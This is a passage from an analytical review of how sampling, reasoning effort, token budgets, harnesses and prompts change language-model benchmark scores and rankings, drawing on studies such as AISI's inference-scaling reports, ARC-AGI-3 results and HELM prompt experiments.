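For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from training, but low temperature alone recovered 67% for one and 54% for the other. Much of the apparent effect of training here therefore comes from less random output. Power sampling beat training on Phi only because training barely improved the model.

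Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with a less random baseline, at a temperature of 0.6, and found a much smaller benefit. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18 to 27% of the gain from training across two Qwen3 models and a Llama model. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely token. It also raised the share of Qwen3-4B's AIME responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%. Sampling can apparently replace training on problems that the pretrained model often solves, but not on those it rarely solves.

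They then looked for what the pretrained model lacked. In their main experiment, the pretrained Qwen3-4B wrote each answer, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's instead. This happened for only about 4% of tokens. They also tried simply making the pretrained model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Score on 120 AIME problems |
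|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.0% |
| Pretrained, made to begin "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Pretrained, made to begin "Alright, I" | 11.6% |
| Pretrained, with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4% |
| Trained | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered nine-tenths of the gain. Few were conspicuous words such as "Wait", and in a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The pretrained model could evidently do most of the reasoning once these choices were made for it. It could not make them itself, though, and the trained model had to run alongside it throughout.

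The result for "Alright" is less certain. Zhang and colleagues say this one word recovers 35% of the gain. But adding "I" halves the benefit, and the pretrained model's score varied by about two points between runs.

### The same training on different families

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two pretrained models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, given identical training on Countdown. In this puzzle, a relative of the Game of 24, the player combines several numbers to reach a target. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

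Before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target far more often than Llama. To test whether this was why Qwen improved more with training, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the examples included backtracking, Llama then improved about as much as Qwen.

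Two control experiments support this explanation. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help. When the examples showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers, Llama did as well as with correct ones, so it had needed search habits rather than solutions to copy. This resembles the earlier result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gained little from a search prompt until Sel and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked searches.

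Increasing model size did not produce all of these habits. Llama 3.1 70B showed more of them than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but it still backtracked little. A general capability index would rank the 70-billion-parameter Llama above the small Qwen and could easily fail to show how little the Llama model backtracks.

However, the gap between Qwen and Llama is not universal. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with the same recipe and tested them on MATH-500. The last two columns are derived from the models' scores.

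| Model | Before and after training | Points | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% → 59.3% | 13.1 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1% → 84.4% | 13.3 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 89.3% | 13.3 | 0.97 |

On MATH-500, Llama gained as many points as the Qwen models, although its gain in log odds was smaller. Countdown requires trying combinations and backtracking when they fail, which Llama rarely did. Many MATH-500 problems can be solved by direct calculation, so lacking these habits probably matters less there. The difference between the model families seems to come from how well their existing habits suit the task, not from a general ability to learn from rewards.

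### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts a 2025 report by Shao and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on MATH-500 and AIME even when the training rewards were random, depended only on the answer's format, or went to wrong answers. Such rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem, so the result made gains from reasoning training harder to interpret.

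*Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes this to contamination. On this account, some of the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, and the later training switches the model from working out answers to retrieving memorized ones. That is plausible for MATH-500, since Fang and colleagues found about a third of it in open training datasets.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require leaked questions. Training algorithms clip their updates, which limits how much one step can change a token's probability. With random rewards, the clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's output is. This fits Karan and Du's finding that lowering the temperature alone raised the Qwen models' scores by 13 to 19 points. Training that only makes a model's output less random could therefore produce a large gain.

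*Probe with Participation Trophies* found that random rewards can also improve OLMo-2. Some runs with random rewards on later versions of the model reached high accuracy on synthetic problems that are unlikely to have leaked into its training data. Early versions barely improved under either kind of reward. Contamination may still explain part of Qwen's gain on public benchmarks, but it cannot be the only reason random rewards work.

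To measure what a model learns from correct rewards, experimenters therefore need a control model trained on random rewards. They also need to sample the original model at a sensible temperature. Without both, a model family whose output starts out more random will seem to benefit more from reasoning training.

### Thinking levels in finished models

Outsiders can rarely get the pretrained version of a leading commercial model, but they can often change how long the finished model thinks. *GIM*, a benchmark from Meta, tested 11 models at several thinking levels on 820 new problems. The problems were private until then, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

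Its scoring puts every combination of model and thinking level on one ability scale. For ability $\theta$, a problem of difficulty $b$ and a judge with leniency $\gamma$, the expected log odds of the score are

$$a(\theta - b) + \gamma,$$

where $a$ describes how sharply the problem separates strong from weak models. A gain in $\theta$ is thus a gain in log odds, scaled by $a$ for each problem. Missing answers caused by technical failures don't count as wrong. This matters at high thinking levels, where such failures are more common.

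| Model | Gain in ability from low to high thinking |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.74 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.62 |
| GPT 5 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 FL | 0.88 |

These gains are large, since all the models on the leaderboard span only about three units, but they have no consistent relation to capability. Among the Claude models, Opus gained more than the smaller Sonnet, while GPT 5.4 gained less than its smaller Mini version. Each developer also decides what the "low" and "high" settings mean, so a model that reasons very briefly at its low setting will show a larger gain.

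The gains shrink at the top end. Moving GPT 5.4 Pro from high to extra-high thinking added 0.012 to its score, well within the margin of error. Even the strongest configuration got a perfect score on only about 39% of the problems, so the benchmark still had room to show an improvement. The gain could be small because the model is already very capable or because it was already thinking for a long time, and this single result cannot separate the two explanations.

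The gain from more thinking also depended on the type of task. Moving from low to medium thinking raised ability by 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems, 0.37 on quantitative problems and 0.17 on constraint-satisfaction problems. From medium to high, logical problems gained most (0.26), while spatial problems and those testing world knowledge gained only 0.12 to 0.13. A model can use more thinking to work through further steps of an argument, but not to recall facts it never learned.

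### When longer reasoning fails

Extra thinking may also do little when the model is given misleading information. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. They chose the 111 questions in the hardest set because several models without reasoning training had failed each one 10 to 15 times. The table shows how many questions three OpenAI models answered correctly, calculated from the reported percentages.

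| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| o3 | 13 | 19 | 16 |

Pham and colleagues describe these scores as levelling off or declining, but the declines are one to three questions and could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that more effort brought no large gain. Repeated sampling did better in the same test. With five attempts at medium effort, o3-mini answered about 10 questions correctly at least once and o4-mini answered 18, though a user would still have to pick out the right answers.

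Their explanation, which they didn't test directly, is that a longer chain of thought gives misleading evidence more chances to distort the answer. Still, search results can clearly harm a strong reasoner. On a larger set of 254 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% from memory and 11.0% with search results in its prompt. A much weaker 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning rose from 0.9% to 10.6% when given search results. The two models scored almost the same with search results, so R1 seems to have lost correct answers that it could give from memory.

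Making a model reconsider at the wrong moments can lower its accuracy. The trained Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" about six times per answer on AIME, and Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce this habit in the pretrained model with a rule. When they forced the pretrained model to write "Wait" at points where the trained one often did, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Under a looser rule, all 282 answers with six or more forced pauses were wrong. Some of those answers may have had so many pauses because the model was already repeating itself, but the drop in the overall score shows that the first rule did harm.

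## Agents: token budgets and harnesses

An agent takes an action, such as running a command or making a move in a game, and reads the result before acting again. A long task can take hundreds of steps. Evaluators usually cap the tokens an agent may use, and the harness determines how much of its earlier work the agent can still see. Newer models have generally gained more from larger token budgets, at least on tasks where they can check their own progress. Changing the harness can have an even larger effect, but few models have comparable scores on two harnesses.

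### How reliability limits the use of a budget

As calculated earlier, an agent that gets each step right with probability $q$ and cannot repair a mistake completes $n$ steps with probability $q^n$. The longest task it completes at least half the time has about $0.69/(1-q)$ steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that task about ten times as long. For example, the longest such task is 34 steps at $q = 0.98$ and 346 steps at $q = 0.998$.

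Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. Every step uses 10,000 tokens, and a run that hits the budget counts as a failure. The two agents would score as follows.

| Budget per task | Score with $q = 0.98$ | Score with $q = 0.998$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens (10 steps) | 16.3% | 19.6% |
| 1 million tokens (100 steps) | 29.9% | 54.8% |
| 10 million tokens (1,000 steps) | 30.0% | 68.5% |

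The first increase in budget raises both scores. The second increase adds nearly 14 points for the more reliable agent but less than a tenth of a point for the other, which almost always makes a fatal error before step 300. The two agents score nearly the same at the smallest budget and more than 38 points apart at the largest.

Real agents can sometimes repair a mistake. If an agent notices and undoes a failed step with probability $c$ and then tries again, its chance of eventually getting the step right is

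$$\frac{q}{1-c(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 0.98$ and $c = 0.9$, this is about 0.998, so the weaker agent becomes as reliable as the stronger one while taking about 2% more steps. Its success rate on a 300-step task rises from 0.2% to 54%. This works only if the agent can undo its actions, which was not always possible in the simulated app workflows described earlier. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command makes no progress, however large its budget.

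### Success rates at larger budgets

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that newer models made better use of large budgets in security exercises. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released in November 2025 alongside older ones. They set much larger budgets than evaluators usually do, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used harnesses that condensed the history so that a run could continue beyond the model's context window.

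Success rates in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. The newer models kept gaining at the largest budgets, where the older ones gained less. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Before the newer models, extra budget rarely changed results, because many models lost track of the state of the task, failed to recover from errors and planned poorly over long runs. In the step model, too, such failings prevent an agent from using a larger budget.

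On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain takes more tokens than the last. Going from 20 to 40 million tokens adds only as much as going from 2.5 to 5 million. Irregular therefore proposed tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget grows, this figure falls at first because more runs succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. For a more reliable model, the rise should begin at a larger budget.

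AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the harness rather than the model. The models it compared ran on the same type of harness, so the difference between them probably comes mostly from the models. But as with any comparison by release date, the newer models may also have had more training for long tasks.

Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the tests to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. Raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running code. But in its March article,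 AISI mentioned results from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, suggesting that on some software tasks, success stops rising as the budget grows.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI recorded the fewest tokens any observed agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks. This minimum scaled with the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so an hour-long task would need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's own illustration is much steeper, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, so both are rough guides at best. Under either estimate, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

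AISI also estimated how the token budget changes a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes 80% of the time. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The same increase lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The frontier horizon gained more hours, but both grew by similar factors, about seven and six. If tokens had been the only limit, a budget twenty times as large should have made the horizon at least twenty times as long, so errors probably still ended many of the longer runs.

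Across models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A horizon that doubled every five months at the small budget would then double about every three months at the large one. This is AISI's clearest evidence that newer models gain more, because a steeper trend means the larger budget increased their horizons by a larger factor. The two examples alone would imply a much smaller difference between the trends, so most of it presumably comes from other models in the fit.

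The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. In a separate estimate with the 2.5-million-token budget, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already completed the suite's longest tasks nearly every time. Without longer tasks, a larger budget could show little further gain for those two models.

One longer exercise is a simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The news site The Decoder reported that newer models completed more of its stages than their predecessors with the same number of tokens. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

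### When agents do not use a larger budget well

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often made poor use of extra interactions. The study limited the number of queries an agent could make, rather than its tokens, and scored the best result the agent found. In one task, TreeSearch, the agent explores a tree whose nodes hold hidden rewards. Some branches start with high rewards that soon stop growing, while others start low and end much higher. In another, MaxSatSearch, the agent sets true-or-false variables to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible.

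The table gives scores as a share of the maximum. The last row is for a program of a few lines that mixes random exploration with following up good results. All the models in the table ran without reasoning mode.

| Agent | TreeSearch, 36 queries | 48 queries | 60 queries | MaxSatSearch, 36 queries | 48 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
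| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simple program | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 did worse on TreeSearch with 60 queries than the simple program did with 36. The models tended to pick a branch and follow it to the end, so a model that entered a disappointing branch spent most of its remaining queries there. JafariRaviz and colleagues concluded that performance rises only weakly with the budget.

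Within the GPT-5 family, however, the largest model gained most from the extra queries on both tasks. On TreeSearch, it gained 0.19, compared with 0.10 for nano and 0.06 for mini. This matches the pattern in AISI's results, although the table covers only one instance of each task. (Tests on 50 instances of each confirmed that the models generally lagged behind the simple programs.) The pattern does not extend to other families. Qwen3-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, gained about as much as GPT-5 on TreeSearch and nothing on MaxSatSearch.

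More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5-mini scored lower with medium reasoning than without it on all three of the study's tasks. On the third, which was to find the highest point of a hidden curve, its score with 36 queries fell from 0.85 to 0.61. The results table has no reasoning run for the full GPT-5, so the scores for that model may understate what it can do in its usual mode.

Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that, on these tasks, splitting a budget cannot beat the best possible single run, so the models' single runs must have been far from optimal. A new run also isn't committed to a bad branch that an earlier run chose. Replacing the interaction history with a summary at regular intervals helped further.

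These results are compatible with AISI's. After a failed command, an agent usually knows that it has to try something else, but an agent on a disappointing branch of TreeSearch still gets acceptable rewards and no sign that better ones exist elsewhere. The GPT-5 models also came out in August 2025, before the models that AISI found could use much larger budgets.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

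In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the grid puzzles that Greenblatt worked on, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent must work out what its actions do and what the goal is.

A score of 62.7% does not mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each completed level is

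$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}\right)^2\right),$$

and later levels count for more. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human reference gets 1% for the level. One that completed every level with 26% more actions than the reference would score about 63%.

The first harness, which ARC Prize calls Standard, gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own context-management features. For Astra, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the benchmark's semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

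| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter harness scored between 36 and 81 points higher than the Standard one. The gain is smallest where the Standard score is highest, but this is almost inevitable because the Provider Adapter scores are all close to 100%. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so small differences within a column mean little.

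On the Standard harness, low reasoning effort scored 18 points below no reasoning, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking into the notes it keeps. ARC Prize did not test this explanation. The Provider Adapter reached its higher scores without a larger budget. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

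OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

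Astra at low effort started from a similar score, 17.5%, and gained about 80 points from these features, while Sol gained 25. This suggests the more capable model made better use of its restored memory. The comparison is loose, since Sol ran at maximum effort on a different set of games in its developer's own test. The choice of games probably doesn't explain most of the difference in gains, because Sol's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8%, lower than on the public ones. This is again only one pair of models, both from the same developer.

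Some of the gain may reflect how each developer trains its models, since the same harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so a harness that removes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Another developer's model might depend less on its earlier reasoning, or the harness might remove less of it. After OpenAI published its results for Sol, ARC Prize defended the common harness as necessary for fair comparisons, and The Decoder described a dispute over whether the test had used an older type of interface that lacked important features.

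Claude Opus 5 also seems to have benefited from a different harness. It scored 30.2% at high effort in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Clearing levels is easier than matching human efficiency, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Harnesses that contain strategies for a particular game can have a much narrower effect. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about any game, so a gain from them is better evidence of what the model itself can do.

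Scores for other models also hint that weak models gain little from retained memory. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to November 2026, lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per release without naming the harness. Several scores, such as 96.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, are so far above Astra's Standard score that they probably come from the Provider Adapter. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scored 2.8%. If it also ran with the Provider Adapter, the adapter added at most 2.8 points, because a Standard score cannot be below zero.

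## How direct prompting biases benchmark scores and rankings

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from running the same model on the same games with two different harnesses. Public leaderboards usually report one score per model from a single prompt, so readers cannot tell how much each score would rise with better elicitation, or whether every model's score would rise by the same amount.

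Let $D$ be a model's score with a direct prompt, $E$ its score with better elicitation, and $g = E - D$ the gain. For a strong and a weak model,

$$E_{\text{strong}} - E_{\text{weak}} = (D_{\text{strong}} - D_{\text{weak}}) + (g_{\text{strong}} - g_{\text{weak}}).$$

Direct prompting understates each model's score by that model's gain. It understates the strong model's lead if the strong model gains more, and overstates it if the weak model gains more. The ranking reverses if the weak model's extra gain exceeds the strong model's lead under direct prompting. In practice, $E$ comes from the best method tried so far, so a measured gain is usually a lower bound on the elicitation gap.

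Earlier results illustrate both directions. In Xia and colleagues' puzzle tests, both models had thinking turned on. In Yang and colleagues' programming test, each model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public examples.

| Task and technique | Models | Direct scores | Elicited scores | Direct lead | Difference in gains | Elicited lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover, AoT prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3 | 2%, 0% | 31%, 2% | 2 | +27 | 29 |
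| Programming, two attempts | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5 | 99%, 66% | 99%, 81% | 33 | −15 | 18 |
| Trip Planning, CoT prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3 | 4%, 0% | 26%, 24% | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Trip Planning, AoT prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3 | 4%, 0% | 40%, 30% | 4 | +6 | 10 |

An evaluator who used only direct prompts would conclude that Claude and Qwen3 both fail at Vertex Cover and could not tell Claude's two-point lead from chance. The same evaluator would overstate GLM-5's weakness on the programming tasks, since a second attempt and a simple check remove almost half of its deficit. The Trip Planning rows suggest that the direction of the bias can depend on the technique, even for one pair of models on one task, but the differences are too small to be certain with only 100 instances.

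### Six models on HELM's benchmarks

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is an established framework for testing many models in the same way. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how far its results depend on the prompt. They ran six models on seven benchmarks of general reasoning, mathematics and medicine, with over 5,000 questions in all. The baseline was a common HELM set-up, which gives an instruction and the question, with no solved examples and no request for reasoning. They compared it with four alternatives:

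- HELM's instruction in a more structured template.
- The same template with a request to reason step by step.
- A method that collects the model's own successful answers to training questions, tries 16 random sets of up to three as worked examples, and keeps the best set.
- A method that also has a model write new instructions, then searches for the best combination of instruction and examples.

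The two search methods used only training and validation questions, not test questions, to choose prompts. The table gives average scores over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | HELM baseline | Step-by-step reasoning | Best of the four alternatives | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
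| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

The baseline understated scores by about six points on average, and by more for weaker models. The gap between the first- and last-ranked models shrank from 23 points to 13. With so many questions, luck in the baseline scores can explain very little of this. But the trend depends heavily on o3-mini, the only reasoning model, and on Qwen3 4B, the smallest and newest model. Only OpenAI has two models in the table, so the study cannot separate the effect of capability from that of model family.

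Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement and added 164 tokens to each prompt. The search methods added more than 1,700 tokens and raised the average by at most another 0.3 points.

Giving each model its best prompt changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. Giving every model the plain step-by-step prompt changed the ranking on the same five, so the changes do not depend on choosing a different prompt for each model. Some of these changes mean little. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, Claude overtook o3-mini, which had originally led by only 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about three points on each score.

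Other changes were substantial. On MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical value, o3-mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% at baseline. With each model's best prompt, they were roughly tied, with o3-mini at 34.7% and Claude at 35.3%. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini to more than six ahead.

Averaged over all the benchmarks, o3-mini's lead over Claude, the second-best model, fell from about six points to three. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, it rose from 0.6 to 4.3 points, though with 446 questions that increase could be due to chance. Most of o3-mini's gain on GPQA came from the new template alone, which raised its score from 57.6% to 66.6% without a request for reasoning.

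Even the best scores probably understate what some of these models can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never exceeded 84.0% on grade-school mathematics, well below the 91.9% that Qwen3 4B reached. Aali and colleagues limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. The ranking also depends on which improved prompt is used. With GEPA, another search method, GPT-4o beat Gemini on MMLU-Pro by 73.2% to 69.5%, but with the best of the other prompts, Gemini led by 75.4% to 71.1%.

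### When a question is harder to answer than it needs to be

In the HELM study, the weakest model gained most, whereas on Vertex Cover, Claude gained more, though it was probably the stronger of the two models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses an idea from child psychology that helps explain the difference. A child may fail a test of some ability because of what psychologists call task demands, such as a confusing question or an answer that is hard to express. Hu and Frank predicted that these demands would hide more of a small model's ability than a large one's.

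Researchers tested 13 pretrained models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a harder and an easier test of the same knowledge. For number patterns and trick questions, the harder test required the model to write the answer, while the easier one only required it to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong options. For word prediction and grammar, the harder test asked the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences is more grammatical, while the easier one measured the probability it gave to the word or sentence itself.

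The easier method generally produced better results, and the difference shrank as models grew. This interaction with size was statistically significant for number patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for trick questions. The Pythia and OLMo families were exceptions on some tasks. Pythia's gap stayed about the same across model sizes on the two reasoning tasks, and on grammar both families stayed near chance when they had to answer the question. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training on number patterns and word prediction, and found that the easier method revealed its abilities earlier.

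Guessing weakens part of this evidence. A model that cannot solve a problem will still assign the higher probability to the right one of two options half the time, but it will almost never write the right answer by luck. The weakest models would therefore show a large gap on the reasoning tasks even if they had no hidden ability. Word prediction avoids this problem because it compares probabilities directly, so it gives the strongest support for the claim.

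The later HELM results, from newer instruction-tuned models, point in the same direction. But the pattern does not extend to every technique. Like Hu and Frank, Ruan and colleagues studied pretrained models, but they found that the log-odds gain from chain-of-thought prompting rose with capability. Hu and Frank also measured three of their four gaps in log odds, so neither the type of model nor the measurement scale explains why the trends have opposite signs. The trends probably differ because the two changes in method require different things of the model.

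Reading off a probability removes work unrelated to the ability being tested, which helps models that do that work badly. A chain of thought or a demonstrated search gives the model a longer procedure to carry out, which helps models that can complete it. An evaluator can therefore guess the direction of the bias before running a second prompt. Confusing instructions and awkward answer formats probably make weak models look worse than they are, while leaving out a demonstration of a long procedure probably lowers strong models' scores the most. Asking a model to reason step by step can help in either way. For Qwen3 4B, it may mainly have removed the difficulty of answering without intermediate steps.

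### Random variation and settings

A difference between two gains is hard to measure because it combines the errors of four scores. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. A single run of each model with each prompt will therefore often give the wrong direction for the bias.

Errors of this size are common on small mathematics tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines which tokens the sampler picks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the range of scores across runs, because the score on 30 independently answered problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The highest standard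 deviation in their main results on the 2024 AIME contest, which has 30 problems, is 8.9 points.

This is still enough to change a ranking. Two of the tested models, STILL-3 and Open-RS1, started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged 34.7% and 28.9% over ten runs on that contest, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 6.0 points. If an evaluator ran each model once, Open-RS1 would score higher about a quarter of the time. With ten runs each, its average would be higher about 1% of the time. But more runs do not make the 30 problems more representative, so a different contest could still produce a different order.

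Settings that papers often don't report affected scores about as much as the random seed did. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. Setting the output limit too low also reduced scores, because the models ran out of tokens before they answered.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared prompt formats and found that models did best with a mathematics instruction inside their own chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Leaving out the template lowered scores, particularly for instruction-tuned models, though pretrained models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without it. Giving every model identical text may therefore be unfair, and it is fairer to give each model the format its developer trained it on.

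Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models under common settings. The OpenRS developers had reported that further training with reinforcement learning improved their models by 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. In the new test, the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same model, reached 37.0%, and its improvement held up across benchmarks.

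### What published evaluations disclose

A reader can allow for these biases only if a paper describes how its researchers ran the model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, checked how often papers do this. They searched a database of academic papers published from 2022 to early April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, education, programming, science and other fields. They used a DeepSeek model to extract the details from the abstracts, and from the full text of the roughly one quarter of papers for which they could obtain it. Two people independently coded a sample to check the more subjective judgements.

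Of 1,044 papers on models with an optional or built-in reasoning mode, only 23 (2.2%) stated in the abstract whether reasoning was on. Abstracts are short, so full texts are a better guide, but only 111 of 524 full texts (21.2%) stated it. Papers reported prompting strategy more often than any other setting, in 71.9% of full texts. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 gave every setting that applied to their model.

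The omission matters because turning on thinking can completely change a result, as it did for Qwen3 on Trip Planning. If a paper gives only the model's name and the prompt, readers cannot tell whether thinking was on.

About half of the abstracts (52.5%, interval 47 to 58%) also stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested. Such claims extend one model's score in one set-up to models that were not tested. The odds of an abstract making such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

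The models tested in papers were often well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model in each paper with the leading model at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The size of this gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a usable index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

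None of this shows that the papers reached false conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any evaluation with a newer model or better elicitation, so they do not know which results would change. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference (−0.29 index points, interval −0.79 to 0.20). The audit therefore gives no sign that outdated models are the main source of negative findings.

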